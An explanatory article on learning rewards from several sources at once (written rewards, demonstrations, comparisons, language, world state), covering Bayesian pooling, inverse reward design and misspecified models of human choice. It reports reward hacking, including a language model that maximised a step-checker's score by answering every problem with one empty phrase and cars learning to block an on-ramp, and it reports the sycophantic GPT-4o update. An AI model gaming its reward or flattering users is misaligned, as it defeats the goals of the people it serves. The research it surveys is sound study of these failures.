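# Combining several reward specifications and models of human preference instead of relying on one

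## Why one specification of what people want is not enough

An AI system that pursues a goal needs that goal in a form it can compute with. People can write a rule for scoring outcomes, show the system what to do, pick the better of two attempts, or say what they want. A specification is any such way of defining what the system should pursue. Each one departs from what people want in a different way, so researchers in robotics, language model training, and the theory of voting and bargaining have studied whether a system should use several at once. The idea has no standard name, and work on it usually appears under other headings.

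### The basic terms

A reward function gives a number to each state or outcome, and the system tries to make that number large. For a kitchen robot, it might give 3 points for each cake on the table and 1 point for each slice of avocado toast. Reward functions are harder to write for kitchens than for chess, where *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) simply gives 1 to a win, −1 to a loss and 0 to every other position. A policy is a rule that determines what the system does in each situation, such as "if there is dough on the counter, bake a cake".

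Many methods in this field assume that the reward is linear in features, which are measurable properties of the state, such as the number of cakes. If f(s) is the list of feature values in state s and θ is a list of weights, the reward is r(s) = θ·f(s), the sum of each feature times its weight. A policy's feature expectations are the average amounts of each feature it produces. If the robot makes one cake on four mornings out of five and one slice of toast on the fifth, its feature expectations are 0.8 cakes and 0.2 slices a morning. With weights of 3 for cakes and 1 for slices, its expected reward is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6. Two policies with the same feature expectations have the same expected reward, whatever the weights.

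Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that earns high reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour, much as a houseguest who sees everyone take off their shoes at the door might conclude that the hosts care about the floors. This inference needs a rationality model, an assumption about how a person's preferences produce their choices, including their mistakes. In the most common model, Boltzmann rationality, the probability that a person chooses an option increases exponentially with its reward, and a parameter beta sets how reliably they choose better options.

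A proxy reward is a substitute for what people want, and the two may differ. For example, a restaurant might pay its waiters by the number of tables they serve. Most diners like quick service until the waiters start hurrying them out.

### Where the information comes from, and how it misleads

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) lists ten kinds of human behaviour that carry information about the reward a person has in mind, including switching a robot off. The literature on combining such information mostly uses five sources.

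Written rewards leave things out. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot whose owner asks it to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase on the way. The reward covers only the door, so the robot walks straight over the vase. A subtler error is to reward a step towards the goal as if it were the goal. Van Roy's example has a waiting area worth 0, an unpleasant step worth −1, and a prize worth a large amount M that the agent can reach only through the step. After each prize, the agent goes back to the waiting area for a long time. The best policy is to keep going for the prize. But if the designer credits the step with M/20 because it leads somewhere good, and the waits are long enough, an agent that maximises this proxy stays at the step. It then receives M/20 at every moment by the proxy but −1 by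 the true reward, which is the worst average possible in the example.

Demonstrations contain the demonstrator's mistakes. *Aligning Robot and Human Representations* (2023) points out that a system that copies demonstrations also copies these mistakes, and performs poorly when conditions change. A system that infers a reward from demonstrations can do better in new conditions, but only with a decent model of the human. Such models are often wrong about what the person could have done. According to *I Know What You Meant* (2020), a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people can give any demonstration. Someone using a clumsy joystick may steer a robot wide of an obstacle because the joystick doesn't allow a tighter curve, but the method will infer that they wanted the wider path.

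Comparisons avoid some of this, since the person sees both options. One demonstration rules out more candidate rewards than one comparison, as Jeon and colleagues illustrate. But demonstrations only tell us about paths that begin from the same starting point, while a person can compare any two paths. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that the full set of comparisons therefore leaves fewer rewards open than the full set of demonstrations. Comparisons can still mislead if people judge the options differently from how the method assumes. Van Roy recounts a 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues in which people chose between short clips of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. People favour clips that end in a promising position, such as near the top of a ladder on the way to a key, as well as clips that contain more reward. The method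 assumed that they only added up the reward inside each clip. As a result, the learned reward assigned the value to the ladder itself, and the trained agent climbed to the top and stalled there.

Statements about what people want are easy to collect but imprecise. An instruction like "do not go over the water" leaves many routes equally acceptable. People also say things for reasons other than accuracy, such as to be polite or to look good.

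The last source of information about what people want is the state in which they have left the world. In an example from AIhub, a visitor who finds a large house of cards knows not to knock it down, because somebody must have worked hard to build it. Shah and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm that simulates what the owner could have been doing before the robot arrived and infers which rewards would explain the scene. An unbroken vase in the middle of a busy room suggests that the owner took care to avoid it, and the robot went around the vase without being told to. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach from small grid worlds to simulated robot bodies, where a single observed state was enough to reproduce a particular skill.

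This source can give wrong or incomplete information about what people want. When Shah and colleagues put a vase in a corner that the owner had no reason to pass, the fact that it was intact was no evidence that she cared about it. The algorithm gave the vase almost no weight, and the robot broke it. The robot avoided the vase when the algorithm did not know where the owner had started and so had to consider more routes. In another test, a battery was missing and a toy train was running. The algorithm inferred both that the owner wanted the train to run and that she disliked batteries, because the two explanations fit the scene almost equally well. People also want some things that they did nothing to bring about. For example, we want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, but no record of human action would reveal that preference.

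The best type of feedback can depend on the task. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained agents on six types of feedback in ten simulated environments. Descriptions of features generally gave the best results, but demonstrations worked best in a swimming task. The feedback came from programs with access to the true reward, so the study is evidence that the types carry different information, but not much evidence of how real people's errors differ between types.

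Training can magnify small errors in any of these sources. Overoptimisation means pushing a proxy reward so far that the true objective gets worse. The two rise together at first, but once the easy gains run out, further gains in the proxy come from places where it differs from the true objective, and the true score falls. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) with demonstrating the effect in learned reward models. An inaccurate proxy does not always cause overoptimisation. A proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant gets every value wrong but still ranks every answer correctly, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case of overoptimisation in *Reward Under Attack*. They trained a small language model on competition mathematics, using as its reward the score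 from a second model that checks solutions for wrong steps. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 and accuracy fell to 0%. The model had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step", which contains no wrong steps. Accuracy had little room to fall, since a parallel run with a different scorer never got above 3 or 4%, but the failure was not visible in the reward.

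### Toast and cake

Several sources of information about what a person wants can be checked against each other for agreement. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) starts with an example in which two sources conflict. Alice says she wants avocado toast, which is healthy, but she eats cake nearly every time she has the choice. A method that learns from language may infer with high confidence that Alice prefers toast, while a method that learns from choices may infer with equal confidence that she prefers cake.

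At least one of the two results is wrong, and neither shows which. Perhaps Alice said "toast" to impress her friends, which the language method doesn't account for. Perhaps she really does want to eat better but gives in at the counter, and the choice method doesn't account for weakness of will. More data of the same kind makes things worse, because each method becomes more confident in its own answer as Alice keeps saying "toast" and choosing cake. A better model of Alice would help, but her behaviour alone cannot settle which model of her mistakes is right.

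Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that the system should fall back on uncertainty here. It can still act while uncertain. In their toy kitchen example, both cake and toast begin with dough, so a robot that is unsure which to make can prepare the dough and then wait until it knows more.

### Where the mixing happens

Proposals for using both of Alice's signals differ in the stage at which they combine them, and much confusion in the area comes from conflating these stages.

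A system can treat Alice's remark and her breakfast record as evidence about a single hidden reward function, and weigh them together before it commits to one. The result is a posterior, a probability distribution over the reward functions that might be hers.

Another option is to combine the candidate objectives, which are the reward functions that the available sources do not rule out. Each source has already produced a reward function, one for toast and one for cake, and an aggregation rule turns them into one choice. The simplest rule is a weighted sum, which Shah and colleagues used to combine the reward they inferred from the room with the reward the owner had written.

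The system can also mix policies, each produced by a different objective. It can alternate between them, or follow one while staying close to another.

Whether the robot adds objectives or mixes policies changes what Alice gets for breakfast. Suppose the cake objective gives 3 points to cake, 2 to pasta and none to toast, and the toast objective gives 3 to toast, 2 to pasta and none to cake. If the robot adds the objectives, pasta wins with 4 points against 3 for each of the others, so it makes pasta every day. If it mixes the policies evenly, it makes cake half the time and toast half the time. Daily pasta is worth 2 points by either objective and the mixture averages only 1.5, so adding looks better here. However, the sum depends on the scale of each objective. Multiplying every number in the cake objective by ten leaves its ranking of the breakfasts unchanged, but the sum then favours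 cake every day, while the mixture of policies stays the same.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, and that their relative weights shape the result. An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 added, among other changes, a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model began to flatter people and to endorse their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding this behaviour in check. The new signal was often informative on its own, so adding an informative signal doesn't guarantee a better mixture.

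### One person's wishes and many people's

Some of the rules for adding up rival objectives also appear in voting theory and welfare economics, where the objectives belong to different people. Krasheninnikov and colleagues connect simple addition to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which suggests that maximising a fixed weighted sum of several agents' utilities leads to outcomes that cannot be improved for one agent without making another worse off. The result holds when the utilities are correctly specified, which is in doubt in Alice's case.

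If Alice and Bob want different breakfasts, both preferences count, and serving cake on some days and toast on others may be fair. When two interpretations of what Alice wants conflict, however, a mistaken one deserves no weight, and an even split may just give her the wrong breakfast half the time. A well-chosen question to Alice could resolve this conflict, whereas further questions to Alice and Bob may confirm that they want different things. The distinction is less clear when Alice wants to eat healthily on reflection but wants cake at the counter. Then neither interpretation is simply a mistake, and a compromise between them may be the best option.

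## Treating every source as evidence about one hidden reward

One way to use several specifications is to suppose that a person has a single true reward function, and that whatever she writes, demonstrates, chooses or says is noisy evidence about it. Evidence can be incomplete or even mostly wrong and still be useful, as long as it is more likely under some rewards than others. Suppose a robot's owner writes a reward that doesn't mention a vase, then gives a demonstration that steers around it. On this view the two don't conflict, because only the demonstration carries information about vases.

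The case for this view is strong. Different sources have different gaps, so one can settle what another leaves open, and discarding any of them loses information. Nobody has to set the weight of each source by hand, because each counts according to its reliability. The robot also learns which parts of the reward are still uncertain and can ask about them.

### Multiplying the clues

Call the reward r and the two pieces of evidence d₁ and d₂. Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

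P(r | d₁, d₂) ∝ P(d₁ | r) × P(d₂ | r, d₁) × P(r)

P(r) is the prior, the probability of each reward before any evidence. The other two factors are likelihoods, which measure how probable the evidence would be if r were the true reward. The ∝ sign means the robot still has to rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

The middle factor is awkward. It asks how probable Alice's breakfasts are given both her reward and what she has said about breakfast. Most methods assume that once we know her reward, her remarks tell us nothing more about her choices. This is conditional independence, and it lets the robot multiply two separate likelihoods:

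P(r | d₁, d₂) ∝ P(d₁ | r) × P(d₂ | r) × P(r)

Suppose the robot starts out thinking Alice is equally likely to want toast or cake. People who want toast say "toast" 90% of the time, and people who want cake say it 30% of the time, to look good. People who want toast pick cake on 40% of mornings, and people who want cake pick it on 80%. Alice says "toast" and picks cake. The probability of doing both is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 for someone who wants toast and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for someone who wants cake, so the robot concludes that Alice wants toast with probability 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.24) = 60%.

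If Alice says "toast" again five minutes later, the robot multiplies by 0.9 and 0.3 again, and its probability for toast rises to 82%. But the formula counts the second remark in full even though it adds very little evidence, because the same friends are still at the table and whatever made her say it the first time probably made her say it again.

### A written reward as a clue

A written reward can also be treated as evidence about the hidden reward, though it seems the hardest source to treat this way because a reward function is what the robot is trying to find. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Inverse Reward Design* that designers write a reward with particular environments in mind and check that it works there. The reward is therefore good evidence about what the designers want in those environments, but no evidence about anything those environments did not contain.

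In their example, a designer wants a robot to drive to a target. She expects only grass and dirt, so her reward favours short routes and prefers dirt to grass. The robot then comes across lava, which she never considered. If it optimizes her reward as written, it may drive through the lava.

The robot can avoid this by asking why she would have written that reward. Call her written weights θ̃ and her true weights θ. A robot that optimises θ̃ in the training environment M produces certain feature expectations, φ̃, such as ten squares of dirt, two of grass and none of lava. That behaviour is worth θ·φ̃ to the designer. If she is Boltzmann-rational, she is more likely to write rewards that lead to behaviour she values:

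P(θ̃ | θ, M) = exp(β θ·φ̃) / Z(θ)

Z(θ) adds up the same exponential over all the rewards she could have written, so that the probabilities sum to 1. Multiplying by the prior gives the posterior over her true weights:

P(θ | θ̃, M) ∝ P(θ) × exp(β θ·φ̃) / Z(θ)

The training environment has no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero for the reward she wrote and for every other reward she could have written. Her true weight on lava is always multiplied by zero, so the likelihood is the same whether that weight is −100 or +100. The robot learns a lot about her views on grass but nothing about her views on lava.

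Z(θ) takes a lot of computation because each term requires the robot to solve a planning problem. One of the approximations that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use amounts to running ordinary inverse reinforcement learning as if the robot had watched β demonstrations with the feature counts φ̃. The more reliable the robot assumes the designer to be, the larger β is.

A robot with the right uncertainty can still drive into the lava. If weights of −10 and +10 are equally likely, the average is 0, and a robot that maximises average reward will drive through the lava just as the literal one does. The researchers therefore made the robot plan for the worst of a sample of weights from the posterior.

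"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on maps of a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. The robot that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than a robot that took the stated reward literally. In one variant, two sensors agreed about the terrain in training but disagreed about lava in the test, and the robot using inverse reward design went to the target that both sensors recognised. It also did better than the literal robot in a harder version with 50 raw sensor features and no lava detector. All the methods struggled when the reward depended on a terrain classifier, which could mistake a lava square for the target.

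A robot cautious enough to avoid everything unfamiliar will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. The method also needs the true reward, or something close to it, to be among the candidates. The researchers supplied the designer's rewards themselves, so the experiment shows what happens if designers make mistakes in the way the formula assumes, but it doesn't test whether they do.

### One reward for each environment

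If a written reward is only evidence about the environment it was written for, a designer can write several. Normally she tunes a single reward across all her training environments, and a change that fixes one often breaks another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let her write a separate reward for each environment and leave it to the robot to combine them:

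P(θ | θ̃₁, …, θ̃ₙ) ∝ P(θ) × P(θ̃₁ | θ, M₁) × … × P(θ̃ₙ | θ, Mₙ)

The separate rewards can look very different without being in conflict. In a room with no vase, the weight on vases doesn't affect behaviour, so the designer can set it to anything and the robot learns nothing from the value chosen.

The researchers tested this in two studies. In the first, thirty participants designed rewards for five grid worlds. In the second, another sixty designed rewards for a robot arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. Everyone used both methods. They saw the path the robot should take and adjusted sliders until it followed that path closely. Across the two studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average, and participants rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use. The resulting rewards also had 69.8% less regret (value lost compared with the best possible behaviour) in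 new environments.

Some of that gain could have come from the Bayesian inference rather than from dividing up the work. To check, Ratner and colleagues applied the same kind of inference to the single rewards that people had tuned across all the environments. This lowered regret in the grid worlds, but the rewards designed separately for each environment still did better.

The advantage was clearest when each grid world contained three or four of the five relevant terrains. When all five were present, the designer had to balance them all at once with either method, and the two performed about equally. The time saving was not statistically significant with three, seven or nine environments. The participants also knew the right path in advance, so the studies tested how well people can express a known goal in numbers, which is easier than working out the goal.

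The formula assumes that the designer's errors in one environment are independent of her errors in the next. That seems optimistic when the same person uses the same sliders each time. If she misunderstands what a slider does, she may make the same mistake in five environments, and the robot will treat it as five independent pieces of evidence.

### Every kind of feedback as a choice

Jeon and colleagues extend this reasoning to the rest of human behaviour. Their framework, reward-rational implicit choice, treats each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, which the person may never have seen written down. To interpret it, the robot needs to know what the options were, and what each would have meant for its own behaviour. They call the second part the grounding, ψ. If the person chooses c from the set C, then:

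P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C.

This is useful because a robot can then learn about the reward from actions that don't look like statements about it, such as a person switching the robot off. The person could either press the switch, which keeps the robot where it is for the rest of the task, or let it carry on. If they press it, the robot can infer that they probably prefer it standing still to whatever it was about to do.

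The options also matter for language. A robot that never moves obeys the instruction "do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stay put would have said so. Praise and scolding work similarly. Studies find that people reward and punish a robot for doing better or worse than they expected, so Jeon and colleagues interpret a scolding as a preference for the expected behaviour over the actual one.

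Once every signal has this form, the robot can combine any mix of signals by multiplying their likelihoods. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot arm that has to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and from a table. A written reward works in two training environments but leaves many other rewards possible, some of which bring the arm too close to the person in new settings. An improved path from the human rules out some of these rewards, and one comparison rules out more. The remaining rewards all produce the right path in all four environments. The researchers chose the feedback themselves, so the example illustrates the method but doesn't test it on people.

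Simple multiplication also leaves some information unused. When someone hits the off switch instead of nudging the arm, her choice suggests that a nudge would not have been enough. Jeon and colleagues propose treating the person's choice of feedback type as evidence too.

The robot has to guess which options the person had, though, and a wrong guess leads to a wrong reward, as with the clumsy joystick, where the tighter curve was never an option.

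### Demonstrations first, then questions

Demonstrations and comparisons are the most natural pair to combine, because one demonstration gives a lot of information about the task as a whole and a comparison can isolate one detail. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, use demonstrations to form a rough posterior, which then serves as the prior for a series of comparisons. They prove that, if people are Boltzmann-rational and the robot asks the questions it expects to learn most from, starting with demonstrations yields at least as much information as starting with comparisons, because the robot can ask better questions once it has a rough estimate of the reward.

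Bıyık and colleagues choose which questions to ask a person by subtracting her own uncertainty about the answer from the robot's. This favours questions that the robot can't answer and the person easily can. An earlier method looked for questions whose answer the robot couldn't predict. By that standard, showing her the same path twice is an ideal question, because nobody can predict which of two identical paths she will pick. Asking whether a car should merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles an hour is almost as uninformative.

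In simulations, a robot given one demonstration and 10 comparisons was as accurate as one given only comparisons: 30 of them in a driving task, 35 in a lunar landing task and 20 in a task with a robot arm. In the arm task, the robot learned more slowly with three demonstrations than with one, though still faster than with none. The arm is hard to control, so the demonstrations were poor, and the researchers explain that the extra ones made the robot more confident in a reward further from the true one.

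They also had 15 people train a real robot arm, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. Participants thought the robot trained with both did the task better, and they preferred that system, but they did not find it easier to use. Each comparison took about 45 seconds to generate. The robot trained on demonstrations alone often learned to put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle. When the obstacle was closer to the robot than in training, the robot sometimes didn't reach for the goal at all.

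### Repairing a written reward

Comparisons can also correct a reward that somebody has already written. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the written reward and learn a correction, g, to add to it:

repaired reward = written reward + g

The system trains a policy on the current reward and compares its behaviour with a reference policy's, such as one that imitates past decisions. It then adjusts the correction g to fit people's preferences between the two. If the written reward ranks a pair correctly, the method aims to keep g near zero for both behaviours. If the ranking is wrong, the method favours lowering the worse behaviour's score and leaving the better one's unchanged. This suits the usual failure, in which a written reward scores bad behaviour too highly.

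The researchers tested the method on four simulated tasks where the written reward was known to fail. In one, the reward was the average speed of traffic, and self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramp so that no other cars could join the highway. The others involved pandemic lockdowns, insulin doses and watering tomatoes. Within the number of comparisons allowed, the repaired reward matched or beat every alternative, including a reward learned from comparisons alone, in all four tasks. After two rounds of repair, it was well ahead in every task except traffic.

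A program with access to the true reward supplied the preferences, with some noise, and each result is an average of three runs. The insulin policy also got worse when trained for longer than during the repairs, so overoptimisation remained possible.

This method treats the written reward as a first draft instead of keeping a posterior. The written reward's influence weakens each round, so the comparisons eventually override it where the two conflict. That is a reasonable way to settle a conflict if we know which source to trust, but we don't know whether to trust Alice's remarks or her breakfasts.

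### Six sources at once

Metz and colleagues had no such ranking for their six types of simulated feedback. They trained a separate reward model on each type and averaged the predictions. They also tried giving more weight to models with less uncertainty, which roughly follows Bayes' rule.

For a simulated running robot, the combination matched the best single type of feedback. For a two-legged walker, it did no better than the average single type, and sometimes worse. In preliminary tests, some smaller combinations did better than all six types together, so adding a source can make the result worse, even when the feedback comes from a program with access to the true reward.

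The weights may be part of the problem. Metz and colleagues measured the uncertainty of each type of feedback by how much the predictions of several models trained on it differed. If a type of feedback is consistently misleading, those models will all learn the same error, so their predictions will be similar and get a large weight.

### When two confident sources disagree

The same problem appears in the simplest possible case of Bayesian pooling. Let x be the number of points by which Alice prefers toast to cake. Her remarks point to +5 and her breakfasts point to −5. The robot assumes that each source equals the true value plus Gaussian noise, the familiar bell curve, with a variance of 1. Its prior is flat, so it favours no value of x in advance. The two likelihoods are proportional to:

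exp(−(x − 5)²/2) and exp(−(x + 5)²/2)

To multiply them, the robot adds the exponents. Since (x − 5)² + (x + 5)² = 2x² + 50, the product is exp(−x² − 25). The factor exp(−25) is the same for every x, so it cancels when the robot rescales, leaving exp(−x²), a bell curve centred on 0 with variance 1/2.

The robot is now about 95% sure that x lies between −1.4 and 1.4, so it is confident that Alice hardly cares what she has for breakfast. Neither source supports this conclusion. Each source's reading is five standard deviations from 0, and noise of this kind produces an error that large less than once in a million readings.

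The posterior also doesn't show that the sources disagreed, since it would be exactly the same if both had pointed to 0. The only sign of the disagreement was the factor exp(−25), roughly one in 70 billion, which the rescaling removed. More data of the same kind makes the robot surer. With 100 readings around each value, the variance falls to 1/200, and the curve is still centred on 0.

Trusting one source more moves the compromise toward that source but doesn't resolve the conflict. If the robot gives the breakfasts a variance of 1/4, the posterior has a mean of −3 and a variance of 1/5. Measured in each source's own standard deviations, that mean is still four away from the value the breakfasts indicate and eight away from the value the remarks indicate.

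The error comes from the robot's assumption that both sources were close to the truth, not from Bayes' rule. Two readings ten points apart make that assumption almost impossible to believe, but the calculation included no other explanation, such as Alice trying to impress her friends, so the robot had to choose the least unlikely value. When sources conflict like this, Krasheninnikov and colleagues widen the set of candidate rewards.

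## Keeping several models of how people choose

When what Alice says conflicts with what she eats for breakfast, the robot can also question its assumptions about how she chooses. If she eats cake on nine mornings out of ten, she may want cake, or she may want toast but give in to temptation, and her breakfasts would look the same either way. To learn anything about her reward from them, the robot needs a rationality model, which supplies the likelihood P(d | r) in Bayes' rule.

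The main argument for using several models of human choice is that nobody has an accurate one. A robot that relies on a single model will mistake some of Alice's errors for wishes, but if it keeps several, it can act on the conclusions they share and ask Alice about the rest. It needs some sensible models to start with, though, and it has to avoid discarding all but one of them as the data come in.

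### One set of choices, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone doesn't determine what an agent wants. They call the rationality model a planner, p, which takes a reward function R and produces a policy π, so p(R) = π. Suppose the robot has watched Alice for so long that it knows π and can predict what she would do in any situation. It still has to split π into a planner and a reward function, and every reward function produces π under some planner. For instance, a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs π is compatible with anything Alice might want.

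Some of these splits are very simple. Alice might want nothing and just act as she does. Or her reward might be 1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else, and her planner might pick the action with the highest immediate reward. We can also reverse both parts, so that her reward is −1 for whatever she does and her planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The same reversal works on any explanation. Every planner p has an opposite, −p, which treats each reward as its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R) and therefore (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. If a rational Alice who loves cake explains the breakfasts, so does an anti-rational Alice who hates cake and always chooses what she hates most. Watching her for longer can't distinguish the two explanations, because they predict the same behaviour in every situation.

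A robot that relies on the wrong split could do very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017) which implies that, without further assumptions, for any policy the robot follows, there is some reward the robot cannot rule out under which that policy has at least half the largest possible regret.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Any correct pair (p, R) produces π when we run p on R, so the pair can't be much simpler than π. But a programmer who already has π can build the trivial pairs above with a few more lines of code, so they are about as simple as any explanation can be. Reversing the signs of a pair also takes only a few lines, so (−p, −R) is about as simple as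 (p, R), and we can't use simplicity to distinguish Alice's reward from its exact opposite.

They also argue that the true explanation is more complex than the trivial ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human choice would have to include the size of every such bias. This part of the argument is a conjecture, but the problem with opposite rewards doesn't depend on it.

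One objection is that simplicity depends on the programming language, since somebody could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their result holds in any language that can briefly express a few basic operations, such as changing a sign or finding a maximum. Taking a program's running time into account doesn't make simplicity enough to identify the true explanation either.

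### Normative assumptions

People work out what others want and often agree about it, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share assumptions that don't come from observation. These "normative assumptions" are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Such an assumption can be much simpler than the reward it helps to identify. For example, assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want is enough to rule out the anti-rational Alice. Boltzmann rationality includes a similar assumption. Reversing the signs of both beta and the reward leaves every choice probability unchanged, so the anti-rational Alice is a Boltzmann chooser with a negative beta. Researchers exclude her by requiring beta to be positive.

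Evidence about how a person reached a decision can also help. In a poker example from the same paper, Alice has a strong hand, but Bob has been betting as if his is stronger, and she calls. She may have judged by her cards, expected to win, and wanted the money, or she may have judged by Bob's manner, expected to lose, and wanted to flatter him by letting him win. The steps of her reasoning would show which explanation is right. Reading those steps from brain activity also requires assumptions, because someone has to decide which pattern of activity represents the cards.

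Researchers can also study human biases one at a time and correct for each. Armstrong (2016), in *What does an imperfect agent want?*, calls this "modelled irrationality" and thinks some automated version may be the best approach. As researchers identify more biases, the rest of a person's behaviour looks more like that of an ideal agent, whose wishes are easier to infer.

### The rival models

In most models of this kind, a person values an action by its immediate reward plus what they expect to follow:

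Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, V(s′) is the value of continuing from there, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Boltzmann rationality then works as before, with Q(s, a) as the reward of each option:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

If beta is 0, people choose at random, and as beta grows they get closer to always choosing the best option. When two options differ in value by 1 point, people pick the better one 73% of the time with a beta of 1 and 88% with a beta of 2.

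This model allows for mistakes, but it always makes the better option more likely. It therefore doesn't fit Alice if she wants toast but eats cake nearly every day. Models of systematic bias represent such behaviour by changing part of the formula for Q.

A myopic person has a smaller discount factor, γ. With a γ of 0.9, a prize of 10 points three steps away is worth about 7.3 points now. With a γ of 0.3, it is worth only 0.27 points, so the person would choose even a small immediate pleasure over it.

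A person with false beliefs uses the wrong P, such as a driver who thinks the road is dry. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, model optimism this way:

P̃(s′ | s, a) ∝ P(s′ | s, a) × exp(τ(r(s, a) + γV(s′)))

A positive τ models an optimist, who thinks good outcomes are more likely than they are, and a negative τ models a pessimist. Replacing part of the sum in Q with a maximum models people who judge an experience by its most intense moments.

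Researchers can try to learn the planner from data instead of writing down the biases, as Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) did in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the 2019 paper's two methods, which trains a neural network with a built-in planning procedure on examples of behaviour with known rewards. Once the network can predict behaviour from a reward, the method takes new behaviour and searches for the reward that would make the network reproduce it. Nobody has extended this method beyond small problems with a countable list of states. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues also tried to learn biases without known rewards, and concluded that this is difficult without some prior knowledge.

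Schwarzer and colleagues leave out the planner and learn to predict rewards directly from behaviour. One network, f, summarises a person's behaviour τ, and another, g, uses the summary to predict the reward in any state s. Training minimises the average of:

(g(s, f(τ)) − r(s))²

The behaviour can be a poor attempt at the task, or not an attempt at all. Pointing at a cup would be enough, as long as the training data include people who pointed at the things they wanted. With enough data, the method provably makes the best possible predictions under standard assumptions, and it scored close to the maximum on the earlier benchmark by Shah, Gundotra and colleagues.

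The method requires people to behave the same way during training as when the method is later used. Researchers can obtain known rewards by giving people a goal and recording how they pursue it. But Alice may be more disciplined when a researcher has asked her to choose healthy food than when she is alone in her kitchen. The reward labels also rest on a normative assumption, because someone has decided that the person recorded really was pursuing the labelled reward.

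### How much a wrong model costs

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested whether reward inference suffers more from people's biases or from modeling those biases wrongly. They simulated people with various biases in random decision problems and a driving task, and inferred their rewards once with the correct model of the bias and once with a Boltzmann model. The Boltzmann model did far more harm than the biases themselves. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby prize because a better one is beyond her planning horizon. A robot that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the far prize can't be much better.

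An approximately correct model of how people choose may still be good enough, but a theorem in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that this isn't guaranteed. For any problem with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, there is a possible true human policy, as close to the assumed model as we like, that makes every demonstrated action the most likely one in its state but leads the robot to infer a badly wrong reward. The squared error in the reward weights is more than half the largest possible between any two candidates. The proof changes the person's probabilities only at the exact actions in the data, as if a driver strongly liked a steering angle of 12.3 degrees but not 12.4.

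Real people are unlikely to have such preferences, so Hong and colleagues add a smoothness condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. Under this condition:

average squared error in the reward weights ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the true and assumed policies

The divergence measures how much the two policies' choice probabilities differ, and c depends on how sharply those probabilities respond to the reward. Halving the divergence halves the bound, so a more accurate model of people gives a tighter bound. In grid worlds and a lunar landing game, including a test with real human demonstrations, small errors in the model did not produce large errors in the reward. But the bound covers only the reward weights, and in some environments a small error in the weights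 can still lead to very different behaviour.

Skalse and Abate (2022), as summarised by Schwarzer and colleagues, reached the harsher conclusion that an incorrect model of behaviour almost always leads to an incorrect reward. Even with unlimited data, assuming Boltzmann rationality leads to the right optimal policies only if the person takes the best action more often than any other. Alice would not meet this condition if she wants toast, because she chooses it on only one morning in ten. This result is compatible with that of Hong and colleagues, who bound the size of the error, while Skalse and Abate ask whether there is one.

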